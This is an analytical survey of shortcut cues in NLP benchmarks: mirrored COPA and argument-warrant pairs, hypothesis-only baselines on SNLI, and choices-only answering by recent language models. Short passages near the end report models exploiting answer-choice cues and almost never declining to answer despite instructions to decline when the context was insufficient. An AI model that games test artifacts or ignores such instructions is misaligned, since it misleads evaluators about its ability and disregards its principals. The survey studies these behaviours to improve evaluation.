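| Design | First item | Second item | Choices-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI2 | "I stopped in my tracks" should beat "I stopped running right where I was" | "I stopped running right where I was" should beat "I continued on my way" | can get both right |
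| Mirrored pair | "I stopped in my tracks" should beat "I continued on my way" | "I continued on my way" should beat "I stopped in my tracks" | gets exactly one right |

### The arithmetic of a mirrored pair

The two items of a mirrored pair differ only in their context, so they are identical when it is hidden. A model that sees only the choices therefore picks the same sentence both times and is right once. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, however many cues the choices contain. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the model scores 0%.

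In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) apply the stricter count to Winograd schemas, an older kind of mirrored pair about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Each pair gets the worse of its two results as its score.

The two ways of counting are related. If B is the share of pairs with both answers right and N the share with both wrong, then

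accuracy = ½ + (B − N) / 2

A model that flips a coin for every item also has an accuracy of 50%, but it gets both answers right in 25% of pairs. The share of pairs with both answers right, B, therefore distinguishes a model that is guessing from one with a fixed preference, which gets both right in none. For a model with 80% accuracy, B must lie between 60% and 80%.

A model can score 50% on mirrored pairs without ignoring the context, because it gets both items in a pair right only if the context affects its scores more than the wording does. Suppose the wording alone gives one choice a lead of 0.5, and each context moves the gap by 0.3 in the right direction. The gaps are then 0.8 and 0.2, so the model picks the same choice both times and gets one right. If each context moves the gap by 0.7, the gaps are 1.2 and −0.2, and both answers are right.

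Mirroring cancels only v, the part of a score that depends on the hypothesis alone. It leaves w, the part that depends on the context and hypothesis together, and w can also reflect a shortcut. For example, a model that picks the choice sharing the most words with the context could get both items right without understanding much of either.

### Cue words in COPA

To look for cues in COPA, Kavumba and colleagues used three measures from Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*:

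- The applicability of a word is the number of items in which it appears in one choice but not the other.
- Its productivity is the share of those items in which the choice containing it is right.
- Its coverage is its applicability divided by the total number of items.

In COPA's 500 training questions, the word "a" appears in only one of the two alternatives 106 times, so its coverage is 21.2%. That alternative is right in 57.5% of these cases, or 61 of the 106. Now take a rule that picks the alternative with "a" and guesses whenever the word is in both or neither. Its accuracy is

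½ + coverage × (productivity − ½) = 0.5 + 0.212 × 0.075 ≈ 51.6%

A productivity below 50% is just as useful, because a model can avoid the word instead. These are the five words with the highest coverage:

| Word | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy from this word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% | 21.2% | 51.6% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% | 17.0% | 51.9% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% | 16.4% | 51.6% |
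| was | 55 | 61.8% | 11.0% | 51.3% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% | 9.4% | 50.5% |

None of these words helps a model much, and some of the imbalances may be accidents. Tossing a coin 106 times gives a split at least as uneven as the one for "a" about one time in seven. An accidental imbalance in the training questions would not help a model answer new ones.

Some cues in the wording of the alternatives do carry over to the test questions, though. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the alternatives without the premise, and it averaged 59.6% accuracy on the test questions over three runs. That is about 48 more right answers out of 500 than guessing would give.

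### Training on mirrored questions

Five fluent English speakers wrote a new premise for each of the 500 training questions. One original premise is "The stain came out of the shirt", with the possible causes "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt". The mirrored question keeps both causes but changes the premise to "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", which makes patching the right answer. The old and new questions together form Balanced COPA.

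Three crowd workers answered 100 questions from each version, and their majority answer was right on 100% of the original questions and 97% of the balanced ones. Agreement fell from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.973 to 0.798, partly because some new premises are easy to misread. For example, the narrator becomes curious after receiving "a package in the mail" but goes to the post office after receiving "someone's package".

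Kavumba and colleagues mirrored only the training set. They tested their models on the original COPA test set, which still contained the cues, so a choices-only model could score above 50% on it. To see whether models used the cues, they split the test questions much as Gururangan and colleagues had split SNLI. They labeled the 190 questions that the choices-only RoBERTa got right in all three runs "easy" and the other 310 "hard".

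On many of the hard questions, the wording points to the wrong answer, so the description of them as lacking superficial cues is not quite accurate. For the choices-only model to average 59.6% overall, it must have got only about 35% of the hard questions right. A model that relies on the wording should do worse on these questions than one that has no cues at all.

Accuracies are percentages averaged over three runs. "Half" means a random half of Balanced COPA's training data, and this half is the same size as the original training set.

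| Model | Training data | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | balanced | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| BERT | balanced, half | 74.3 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa | original | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | balanced | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa | balanced, half | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |

When trained on the original data, BERT scored 12 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones. When it was trained on the balanced data, the difference almost vanished. BERT answered about 17 fewer easy questions correctly and about 8 more hard ones. The drop on easy questions is better supported than the gain on hard ones. The gain of 2.5 points is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, and it shrinks to 0.9 points when the amount of training data is equal.

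So BERT had used cues in the alternatives, but it did not depend on them. Its overall score fell by only two points when training made those cues useless. BERT also seems to have had some relevant ability before it was trained on COPA. Its original training included predicting whether one sentence follows another, and that predictor got 65% to 66% of the test questions right without any COPA training.

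Li and colleagues' 75.4% on COPA came from a BERT trained on the same unbalanced questions, so some of that score probably came from cues in the alternatives, although a model could reach a similar score without them. In these results, BERT's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the three runs, which is more than the two-point lead Li and colleagues found for margin loss.

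### Did RoBERTa use the cues?

In Kavumba and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa did 6.3 points better on easy questions than on hard ones, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared after balanced training, as BERT's did. Kavumba and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the difference suggests some reliance on superficial cues, but their abstract says that RoBERTa "does not appear to rely on superficial cues", which is a stronger claim than their results support.

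RoBERTa's gap is smaller than BERT's partly because RoBERTa makes fewer mistakes overall. It got 8.4% of the easy questions and 14.7% of the hard ones wrong, while BERT got 16.1% and 28.1% wrong. For both models, the error rate on hard questions is about 1.75 times the rate on easy ones.

However, the easy questions may be somewhat easier even without cues learned from COPA's training set. A 2017 system that used word statistics from a large collection of text, and did not train on COPA, also did 6.3 points better on them.

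Kavumba and colleagues also measured how strongly each word in a question affected the model's score. After balanced training, BERT's score became less sensitive to several words with a productivity between 70% and 90%, such as "mother", "went" and "down". They found no clear trend for RoBERTa, which may be why they judged it so favourably. However, a model can also use combinations of words that a word-by-word measure does not capture.

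### Choosing the assumption behind an argument

Niven and Kao used mirrored pairs to test models rather than to train them. They worked with the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a dataset that Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) introduced. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is an assumption, usually unstated, that links a reason to a claim.

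In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. If that were true, the same reason would support the opposite claim.

The way people wrote the warrants left cues. *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues, 2020) explains that annotators wrote the wrong warrant first, then changed it as little as possible to make the right one, typically by inserting "not". Across all 1,970 items, "not" appears in only one of the two warrants 64% of the time (its coverage), and that warrant is right in 61% of those cases (its productivity). A rule that picks the warrant with "not", and guesses on the remaining items, would be right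 about 57% of the time. In the test set, productivity is only 52%, and the same rule would be right between 51% and 52% of the time. A model that does well on the test set must therefore also be using something else.

Niven and Kao trained BERT 20 times, and its best run reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. When they gave BERT only the two warrants from each item, its best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They added these six points to the 71% and concluded that cues explained the whole 77%.

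That sum holds only for the best runs. The median score with the warrants alone was 67.5%, and it fell when BERT also received the reason or the claim. In many runs, BERT barely learned anything from this small dataset, so neither the best run nor the median precisely measures how much each part contributes.

The mirrored test is better evidence. By design, the reason and the wrong warrant together support the opposite claim. Niven and Kao could therefore negate each claim, make the other warrant the right one, and add the new items to the old ones. This doubled the test set from 444 to 888 items. In percent, BERT scored:

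| What BERT received | Original, median | Original, best run | Mirrored, median | Mirrored, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Warrants | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

With the warrants alone, BERT scored almost exactly 50%, as it had to. Even with the whole argument (first row), its best run got only 53%, so changing the claim to its opposite rarely changed BERT's answer in the right direction.

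### What the 53% leaves open

In a correction published with their code, Niven and Kao explain that the training data for the mirrored test contained the original claims but no negated ones. BERT was therefore trained on data in which cues in the warrants helped predict the right answer, then tested on data in which those cues no longer helped. This makes the result narrower than their conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

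In a footnote, they add that training on negated claims raises scores above chance. They attribute this to other cues, which involve the claim and a warrant together, and they kept negated claims out of training partly to prevent BERT from learning those cues.

The paper does not list these cues, but the Google example shows how one might work. The claim that Google is *not* a harmful monopoly goes with the warrant that other search engines do *not* redirect, and the opposite claim goes with the warrant that lacks "not". A model could get both items right by matching the negations, without considering the reason. This rule still works when each warrant appears equally often as a right and a wrong answer, because it depends on how the warrant matches the claim.

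BERT's failure could also come from ignoring negation rather than from a general lack of reasoning. The two items in a mirrored pair differ only in whether the claim is negated, so a model that handled everything else correctly but ignored the negation would give the same answer to both and score 50%.

Kavumba and colleagues propose this as one reason BERT did well after training on mirrored COPA questions. Their new premises describe different events, such as a mended shirt instead of a clean one, so BERT could rely on associations between events. They also note that systems using only word associations already did fairly well on COPA, which suggests that COPA is easier than judging arguments.

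Before the 2019 papers, Habernal and colleagues had already tried reversing claims, adding items with the opposite claim to their training set and doubling its size. Niven and Kao report that this reduced the original, simpler models to chance on the original test. Habernal and colleagues suspected that the paired items were too similar for those models to tell apart. The same change can thus both remove a cue and make the task harder to learn, so a fall to chance does not by itself show how much a model had relied on the cue.

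### Later scores on the mirrored arguments

Rodrigues and colleagues reran six systems from a 2018 competition on this task, using the original and mirrored datasets. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

| System | Original | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| GIST | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| BLCU_NLP | 64.2 | 46.6 |
| NLITrans | 62.3 | 55.5 |
| ECNU | 58.3 | 49.8 |
| SNU_IDS | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| TakeLab | 54.1 | 52.3 |

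These results extend Niven and Kao's finding beyond BERT. The competition's winner, GIST, fell by more than 21 points to exactly 50%. NLITrans stayed about five points above chance. Its earlier training on MultiNLI does not explain the difference, because GIST had also learned from NLI data. BLCU_NLP's 46.6% cannot come from a fixed preference between the warrants, which would give 50%. By the formula for mirrored pairs, BLCU_NLP got both answers in a pair wrong more often than it got both right.

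Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models without training them on the dataset, so the models had no opportunity to learn its cues. They joined each reason, warrant and claim into one text and chose the warrant that gave the text the higher average log-probability per word. RoBERTa-large got 54.3% on the original items and 59.9% on the mirrored version, and BERT-large got 47.7% and 51.7%.

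All nine models in Zhou and colleagues' comparison did better on the mirrored version, whereas trained models had done worse. One possible reason is that language models prefer some wordings to others, which may have led them to wrong answers on the original items but cancelled out on the mirrored ones. RoBERTa scored 59.9%, so at least one language model from 2019 had a modest ability to choose warrants before any training on the task, which qualifies the 2019 conclusion. But Zhou and colleagues also built pairs by changing a few words in existing items, and on these the models tended to repeat their answer when the right one had changed.

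Two years later, trained models did much better. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) used the mirrored dataset and averaged five runs per model. RoBERTa-large reached 81.5%, compared with 90.9% for people trained in the task. A version of BART with extra training on a commonsense knowledge base reached 79.0%, and T5-large reached 74.3%. GPT-2 Medium stayed near chance at 54.0%. By the formula for mirrored pairs, RoBERTa must have got both items right in at least 63% of pairs, which no choices-only model can do.

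But Branco and colleagues also retrained the two strongest models with parts of the input missing. These are their scores in percent, compared with a full-input run of each model:

| Input | RoBERTa-large | BART with commonsense training |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Claim and warrants | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claim and reason | 50.0 | 50.0 |

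Without the claim, the two items in a mirrored pair are identical, which is why models given only the reason and warrants scored exactly 50%. Removing the reason lowered the models' accuracy very little. RoBERTa hardly needed it to choose a warrant, even though the warrant is supposed to connect the reason to the claim.

This fits Niven and Kao's footnote about cues that join claims and warrants. Balancing the warrants did not remove these cues, so mirroring did not make the dataset the reliable standard they had hoped for. The training data may have contributed to this result. Rodrigues and colleagues, from the same research group, list 2,420 training items for the revised dataset, twice the original number. A model trained on all of them is also trained on the negated claims that Niven and Kao had left out.

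Branco and colleagues treat the high score without the reason as a sign of shortcuts. They found no single-word cues strong enough to explain it and no overlap between the test items and the models' pretraining text, so they suspect more complex patterns. The score could also come from judging which choice better supports the claim, which depends on meaning but isn't what the task was designed to test. For example, someone who knows only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly can see that "other search engines do not redirect to Google" supports it better than the alternative. Asking people to answer without the reason would show how often the claim alone is enough.

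Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, call the fight against such correlations a lost battle. The argument task illustrates their point, since a stronger model could still answer without the reason after one kind of cue was removed.

These models, which are small by present standards, appear to be the latest with published scores on the mirrored arguments. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the warrant task among its 46 argumentation tasks, but uses the original dataset, where cues in the warrants still help models choose the right answer. GPT-4.1 led the comparison, with an average F1 of 0.56 on the five reasoning tasks, but that average combines the warrant task with others such as detecting fallacies. The result therefore doesn't show whether newer models do as well as people on the mirrored version.

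### Finding mirrored pairs in existing questions

Writing new contexts takes effort, and the writers may introduce new habits of their own. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, instead built mirrored pairs from questions that already existed. They started with 7,611 multiple-choice questions from six commonsense datasets and proceeded in four steps:

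1. Compare each question's right answer with the wrong choices of other questions.
2. Link two questions if each one's right answer also appears, in the same or nearly the same words, among the other's wrong choices.
3. Select as many links as possible without using any question twice.
4. Give both questions in a link the same two choices, namely their two right answers.

If the choices are "the sun" and "the rain", for example, the answer to one question is "the sun" and the answer to the other is "the rain". The links make each wrong choice plausible, because a question writer had already used something very similar as a wrong choice for that question. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the resulting questions with versions whose wrong choice came from a random question, and all three found the linked choices significantly more plausible.

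The result was 820 questions, or 410 mirrored pairs. Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 language models from the Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi families, with a few solved examples in each prompt. On the original questions, these models often beat random guessing when they saw only the choices. The researchers asked whether this ability explained the models' positions on a leaderboard. If a model ranked high because of cues in the choices, it should rank lower on mirrored pairs, where those cues are useless.

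Balepur and Rudinger compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. The value was 0.88 with five examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so the rankings disagreed about only three or four of them. No model fell far, and Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the 12 was a "choices-only cheater".

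This usefully corrects the impression left by the 2019 studies. A model can score above chance without the question and still rank where it does for other reasons. These models also saw at most ten examples, whereas Niven and Kao's BERT had trained on over a thousand items from one dataset and could learn its cues.

Stable rankings are weaker evidence about how much each model relies on the choices. If cues in the choices added ten points to every model's score, removing them would lower all the scores but leave the order unchanged. This is plausible because the models that ranked higher with the full question also tended to score higher with only the choices. Balepur and Rudinger write in their abstract that the models show no reliance on such shortcuts, but their comparison supports only the claim that reliance did not determine the ranking. Accuracy on the mirrored pairs is more direct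 evidence, because a model using only the choices scores 50% on them, and any reliable gain above that must come from the question.

The mined pairs also come unevenly from the six datasets. Of the 820 questions, 377 are from CommonsenseQA and only 4 are from PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks that supplied 1,838 of the original questions. Short answers recur across questions much more often than the full sentences PIQA uses. The mined pairs are therefore a weak test of PIQA, where a model can score well from the choices alone. When Branco and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the choices, it got 73.5% on PIQA, compared with 79.5% with the full input. On CommonsenseQA, it got 21.8% from the choices alone, close to the 20% expected by chance.

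## Does success without the premise show that a model ignores it?

A hypothesis-only model gets about two thirds of SNLI right, and it is tempting to conclude that ordinary NLI models earn their scores the same way. The argument runs like this:

1. A model that sees only the hypothesis beats the majority baseline.
2. The hypotheses therefore contain cues to the labels.
3. A model that sees both sentences learns those cues in training.
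4. It then answers from the cues instead of comparing the sentences.

The score shows that the cues exist, but it comes from a different model that had only those cues to use. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if the relevant context is hidden, but may learn to do the task properly if it is visible.

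### Keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise

To test whether a model ignores the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger trained one copy of RoBERTa-base on SNLI with both sentences and another on the hypotheses alone. The full-input copy got 91% of the test items right, compared with 70% for the hypothesis-only copy, and tended to be more confident in the correct label. These results don't settle the question, because a model could get 70 points of its accuracy from the hypothesis's wording and use the premise only for the other 21.

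So they edited the test items. They started with items that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, since these were likely to contain cues. The bag-of-words model was a fastText classifier that received both sentences only as a collection of words and short phrases. One author then rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts its original premise, in which the girl walks an ox through a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. The other author labeled the edited items without seeing the original or intended labels, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.78).

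They made 50 edits for each of the six possible label changes. RoBERTa received no further training. Its accuracy on the edited items, in percent, was:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

A model that got the originals right but ignored the premise would score 0% here, because it would repeat every old answer. RoBERTa averaged 73%. If it got 91% of the originals right, as it did on the whole test set, it must have labeled both versions correctly in at least 64% of cases. So RoBERTa does not simply ignore the premise on SNLI.

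The paper gives the 42% result too little attention. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the model as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy on edited examples", which is true of the average and of five label changes, but RoBERTa got only 21 of 50 items right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. With a sample this small, sampling error gives a range of roughly 28% to 56%, which is still well below the other five results.

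The way workers wrote SNLI's sentences may explain this. A new premise that turns a neutral sentence into an entailment has to supply the purpose or descriptive word the worker added, and RoBERTa has to answer "entailment" despite wording that went with "neutral" thousands of times in training. RoBERTa had no general bias against "entailment", as its 90% on former contradictions shows. Some of the 29 errors may also be defensible, because people disagree about where neutral ends and entailment begins.

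A wrong answer on an edited item does not show that RoBERTa ignored the premise, either. As with mirrored pairs, the premise can affect the model's choice, but less than the wording does.

### New information that strengthens or weakens a hypothesis

The other 300 edits came from defeasible inference, a task related to NLI. Each item has a premise, a neutral hypothesis and a third sentence, the update. The task is to say whether the update is a *strengthener*, which makes the hypothesis more likely, or a *weakener*, which makes it less likely. Suppose the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant, and the hypothesis is that he is eating food. The update "He is browsing a menu" is a weakener, since people usually read the menu before the food comes.

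The data came from the SNLI part of δ-NLI, where the updates were written by crowd workers and also contain cues. The task has two possible answers. A RoBERTa model that saw only the update got 65% right, and one that saw the full input got 82%. This time Srikanth and Rudinger kept the premise and the update and rewrote the hypothesis. In one item, an audience listens to a concert in the dark, and the update is that blackout curtains cover the windows. This weakens the hypothesis that the concert takes place at night, because the curtains would be unnecessary then, but strengthens the edited hypothesis that it takes place during the day.

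RoBERTa was right on 76% of the weakeners edited into strengtheners and 75% of the strengtheners edited into weakeners. The drop from 82% is much smaller than the drop on SNLI. On a small group of items, though, the model stayed very confident in the old label after the edit. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute this to strong cues that go beyond single words.

They also checked that the edits had not introduced new giveaway words. The bag-of-words model correctly answered 16% of the edited SNLI items and 24.3% of the edited defeasible items, both below guessing. The scores are low partly because the model's own correct answers had helped to select the items, but they still show that no obvious vocabulary in the new contexts pointed to the new labels.

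### Taking the information out of the premise

RoBERTa has learned the cues in the hypotheses' wording, even though it can use the premise to override them. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested this by giving trained models hypotheses from the easy and hard parts of SNLI, paired with premises that carried no information. Someone who judged the hypotheses against these premises would answer "neutral" almost every time. RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 points higher on the easy hypotheses than on the hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing. Without a usable premise, it relied on the wording, which led to wrong answers on the hard items.

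This is better evidence about the model than the usual comparison of easy and hard items, because in that comparison the model may also be reading the premise. *Don't Learn, Ground* also reports that RoBERTa seemed to respond to modifiers in the hypothesis. Modifiers are typical of neutral sentences, so this fits the 42% result on neutral sentences that an edit had turned into entailments.

The test can't show how often the cues decide an answer when the premise is informative. Together, the two experiments suggest that the model uses both the cues and the premise, and that a clear premise usually outweighs the cues.

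### When the partial-input model fails

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) presents datasets built so that a hypothesis-only model does badly even though solving them doesn't require comparing the two sentences. It is therefore wrong to infer from such a model's failure that a dataset requires the comparison, though this inference is just as common as the reverse.

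The simplest example uses three copies of every SNLI item, each with a different label. The name of the label replaces the premise, so one copy of "Animals are outdoors" has the premise "Entailment", another "Neutral" and another "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence three times with three different answers, so it can't beat chance. A model that sees both parts can read the answer from the premise and score 100% without understanding anything.

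A premise-only model would find that trick at once. Feng and colleagues therefore spread the label over both sentences, using six code words. They put A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
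| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. Knowing only that the premise contains A, or only that the hypothesis contains B, therefore leaves all three labels equally likely, but knowing both determines the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, premise-only and hypothesis-only models score at chance, while a full-input model can label every example correctly.

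A real and less unusual cue of this kind is the match between a negated claim and a negated warrant in the argument task, since neither negation reveals the answer by itself.

The code also shows a limit of the bag-of-words check on the edited premises. A classifier that only adds up evidence from separate words can't solve this table, because no word is evidence on its own. A score of 16% therefore rules out giveaway words in the new premises, but not cues that depend on how the two sentences match, such as shared vocabulary. Srikanth and Rudinger rightly claim only that using the full input is necessary for inference, and don't try to define a sufficient condition.

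### One noun from the premise

Feng and colleagues then looked for cues that span both sentences in SNLI itself. Their BERT classifier got 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. When they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The hypothesis-only version had got 29.9% of items wrong, and the usual method would label these as hard. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of them.

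They traced some of the new correct answers by finding the training items that BERT represented most similarly. In one test item, the premise describes a boy hanging on a pole and smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." From the hypothesis alone, BERT answered "entailment", and its nearest training items were entailments about crying boys. When it was also given the word "camera", it answered "contradiction", and its nearest training items were contradictions about crying children whose premises also ended in "camera". Most of those premises described a child smiling at a camera.

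Feng and colleagues count the added noun as an artifact because it looks useless to a person, but that is debatable. People tend to smile at cameras, so "camera" is some evidence against crying. In their other example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person who knew only that might well guess that the train is a toy and answer "entailment". Some of the 4.5 points may therefore come from weak but real evidence in the premise, and nobody has measured how many. The artificial datasets don't have this problem and are enough to prove the general point.

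SWAG, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a described scene, uses wrong answers chosen to fool a group of simple classifiers, including some given only part of the input. BERT, which was given the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering can make a dataset just hard enough to fool the classifiers used for filtering.

Papers that introduce new datasets still draw the stronger conclusion. *SEA-NLI* takes hypothesis-only scores below chance as a sign that models must reason over both sentences, which doesn't follow even if the hypotheses contain no cues. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) claims only that its hypotheses contain no artifacts, on the grounds that RoBERTa and SciBERT, a model for scientific text, did significantly worse without the premise. That drop is weak support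 even for this smaller claim. RoBERTa also drops from 91% to 70% on SNLI without the premise, although SNLI's hypotheses are full of cues. The hypothesis-only score should instead be compared with the majority baseline. The two models had also trained on a different dataset, so they had no chance to learn cues specific to the new one.

### Answering from the choices by reasoning

The partial-input models of 2018 could do little more than associate wording with labels, so their success was nearly always evidence of a pattern in the data. Current language models can succeed in other ways. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a study of puzzles in which models work out the rules of a language from examples, notes that a test without any context can't show whether a model succeeds by memorization, inference or some other means. It instead removes one example that the solution needs. The scores of Gemini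 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only slightly, and the models almost never declined to answer, although they were instructed to decline when the context was insufficient.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, investigated how such models succeed. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without reasoning first. All of them scored well above chance when shown only the choices, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

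Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the question, but in only 15 when they saw only the choices. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy only slightly. Adding "I don't know" as an extra choice lowered most models' accuracy by a few points but left it far above chance.

The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, that three of the models had produced for ARC questions without seeing the question. They marked every strategy they found in each trace:

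| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Shallow cue | picks 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |
| Recalling a fact | singles out "need energy to survive" as true of all living things |
| Eliminating false choices | spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Naming a pattern among the choices | three of the four resources are non-renewable |
| Inferring the question | decides that the question is about getting reliable results |

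Balepur and colleagues regard only the shallow cues as a clear problem, because the other strategies use knowledge that the questions are meant to test, or skills beyond it. They report that the models used these other strategies more often than shallow cues. A trace that contained a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer on ARC. No strategy reliably predicted success or failure on MMLU.

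In traces where a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the answer was wrong, the guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. Guessing a question did not itself make success more likely, so the difference lay in whether the guess was correct.

### How far to trust a guessed question

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the guess and the answer are not independent. In one ARC item, the choices are oil, coal, trees and aluminum. Gemini generated two possible questions, "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and one about metals, and chose trees because it rated the first as the more common school question. If it had chosen aluminum, a guess that fit that answer would have been about metals and could not have matched the real question, whose answer is trees. A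 wrong answer therefore almost guarantees a wrong guess. A model that picked trees only because they looked like the odd one out could also have guessed the right question afterwards.

Balepur and colleagues checked whether the traces reflect the answers. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning first, and GPT-5 could identify a model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. The researchers also altered the choices in 42 questions that the models had answered correctly, for instance by duplicating the right choice or replacing it with "banana", and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right because these changes are obvious, and a model that mentions them may still not mention a slight preference for certain wording.

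Changing an item shows more convincingly than the trace alone whether a cue produced the answer. One ARC question asks what best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini picked the engine, reasoning in its trace that it was the only choice that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a kitchen item that gives off heat, Gemini wrongly picked the glass bottle, which shows that the cue in the trace did produce the answer for this item.

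### A stricter definition of a shortcut

A larger group turned the guessed question into an automatic test. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, count a question as having a shortcut only if two things are true:

- GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by majority vote, find the right answer from the choices alone.
- The question they infer does not match the real one.

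In one example, a model sees only the answer choices: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It may take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink, or it may infer from the choices that the question is about recycling, which doesn't count as a shortcut.

The number of shortcuts found depends heavily on how a shortcut is defined. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could solve 83% of the questions from the choices alone, but BenchMarker finds a shortcut in only 6%. By this count, more than nine in ten of the choices-only successes are harmless. The share with a shortcut is 12% on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag.

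The 6% is probably too low. BenchMarker asks for the answer first and the question afterwards, so a model may choose an answer for some other reason and then invent a question that fits it. A model may also recognize the choices and recall the original question, since BenchMarker's web search found 47% of TruthfulQA online. A recalled question would count as a match, and therefore as no shortcut. GPT-5, which judges whether the two questions match, agreed with human labels on 82% of a test sample, and an error rate of 18% is large next to a share of 6%.

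### What happens when the question is back

Success without the premise does not show what the models do when given the whole item. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) criticize multiple-choice tests in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, but they concede that a model need not exploit cues in the choices when it can also see the question.

Some evidence suggests that models don't rely heavily on shortcuts when they see the full question. Balepur and colleagues also read traces for complete questions and still found shallow cues, but the model mostly used them to check its answer after solving the problem. In the BenchMarker study, ten models given the full questions averaged 77% both on those with a shortcut and on those without. If the models had relied heavily on shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the questions that had them, unless those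 questions were harder to begin with. Removing the questions with shortcuts also left the ranking of the models unchanged, but so did removing the same number of random questions, so this result is weak evidence.

On SuperGPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well without the question as with it when they did not reason first, so much of their score with the full input may come from the choices. In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, removing the choices instead of the question. Reasoning models were especially good at exploiting choices they could see before they started to reason. They do this partly by working backwards from the choices or eliminating unlikely ones, which a model can do while still relying on the question.

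### What each result supports

Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", since a high score means that a full model *might* be neglecting the context. The other tests can narrow this down, some for the dataset and some for the model:

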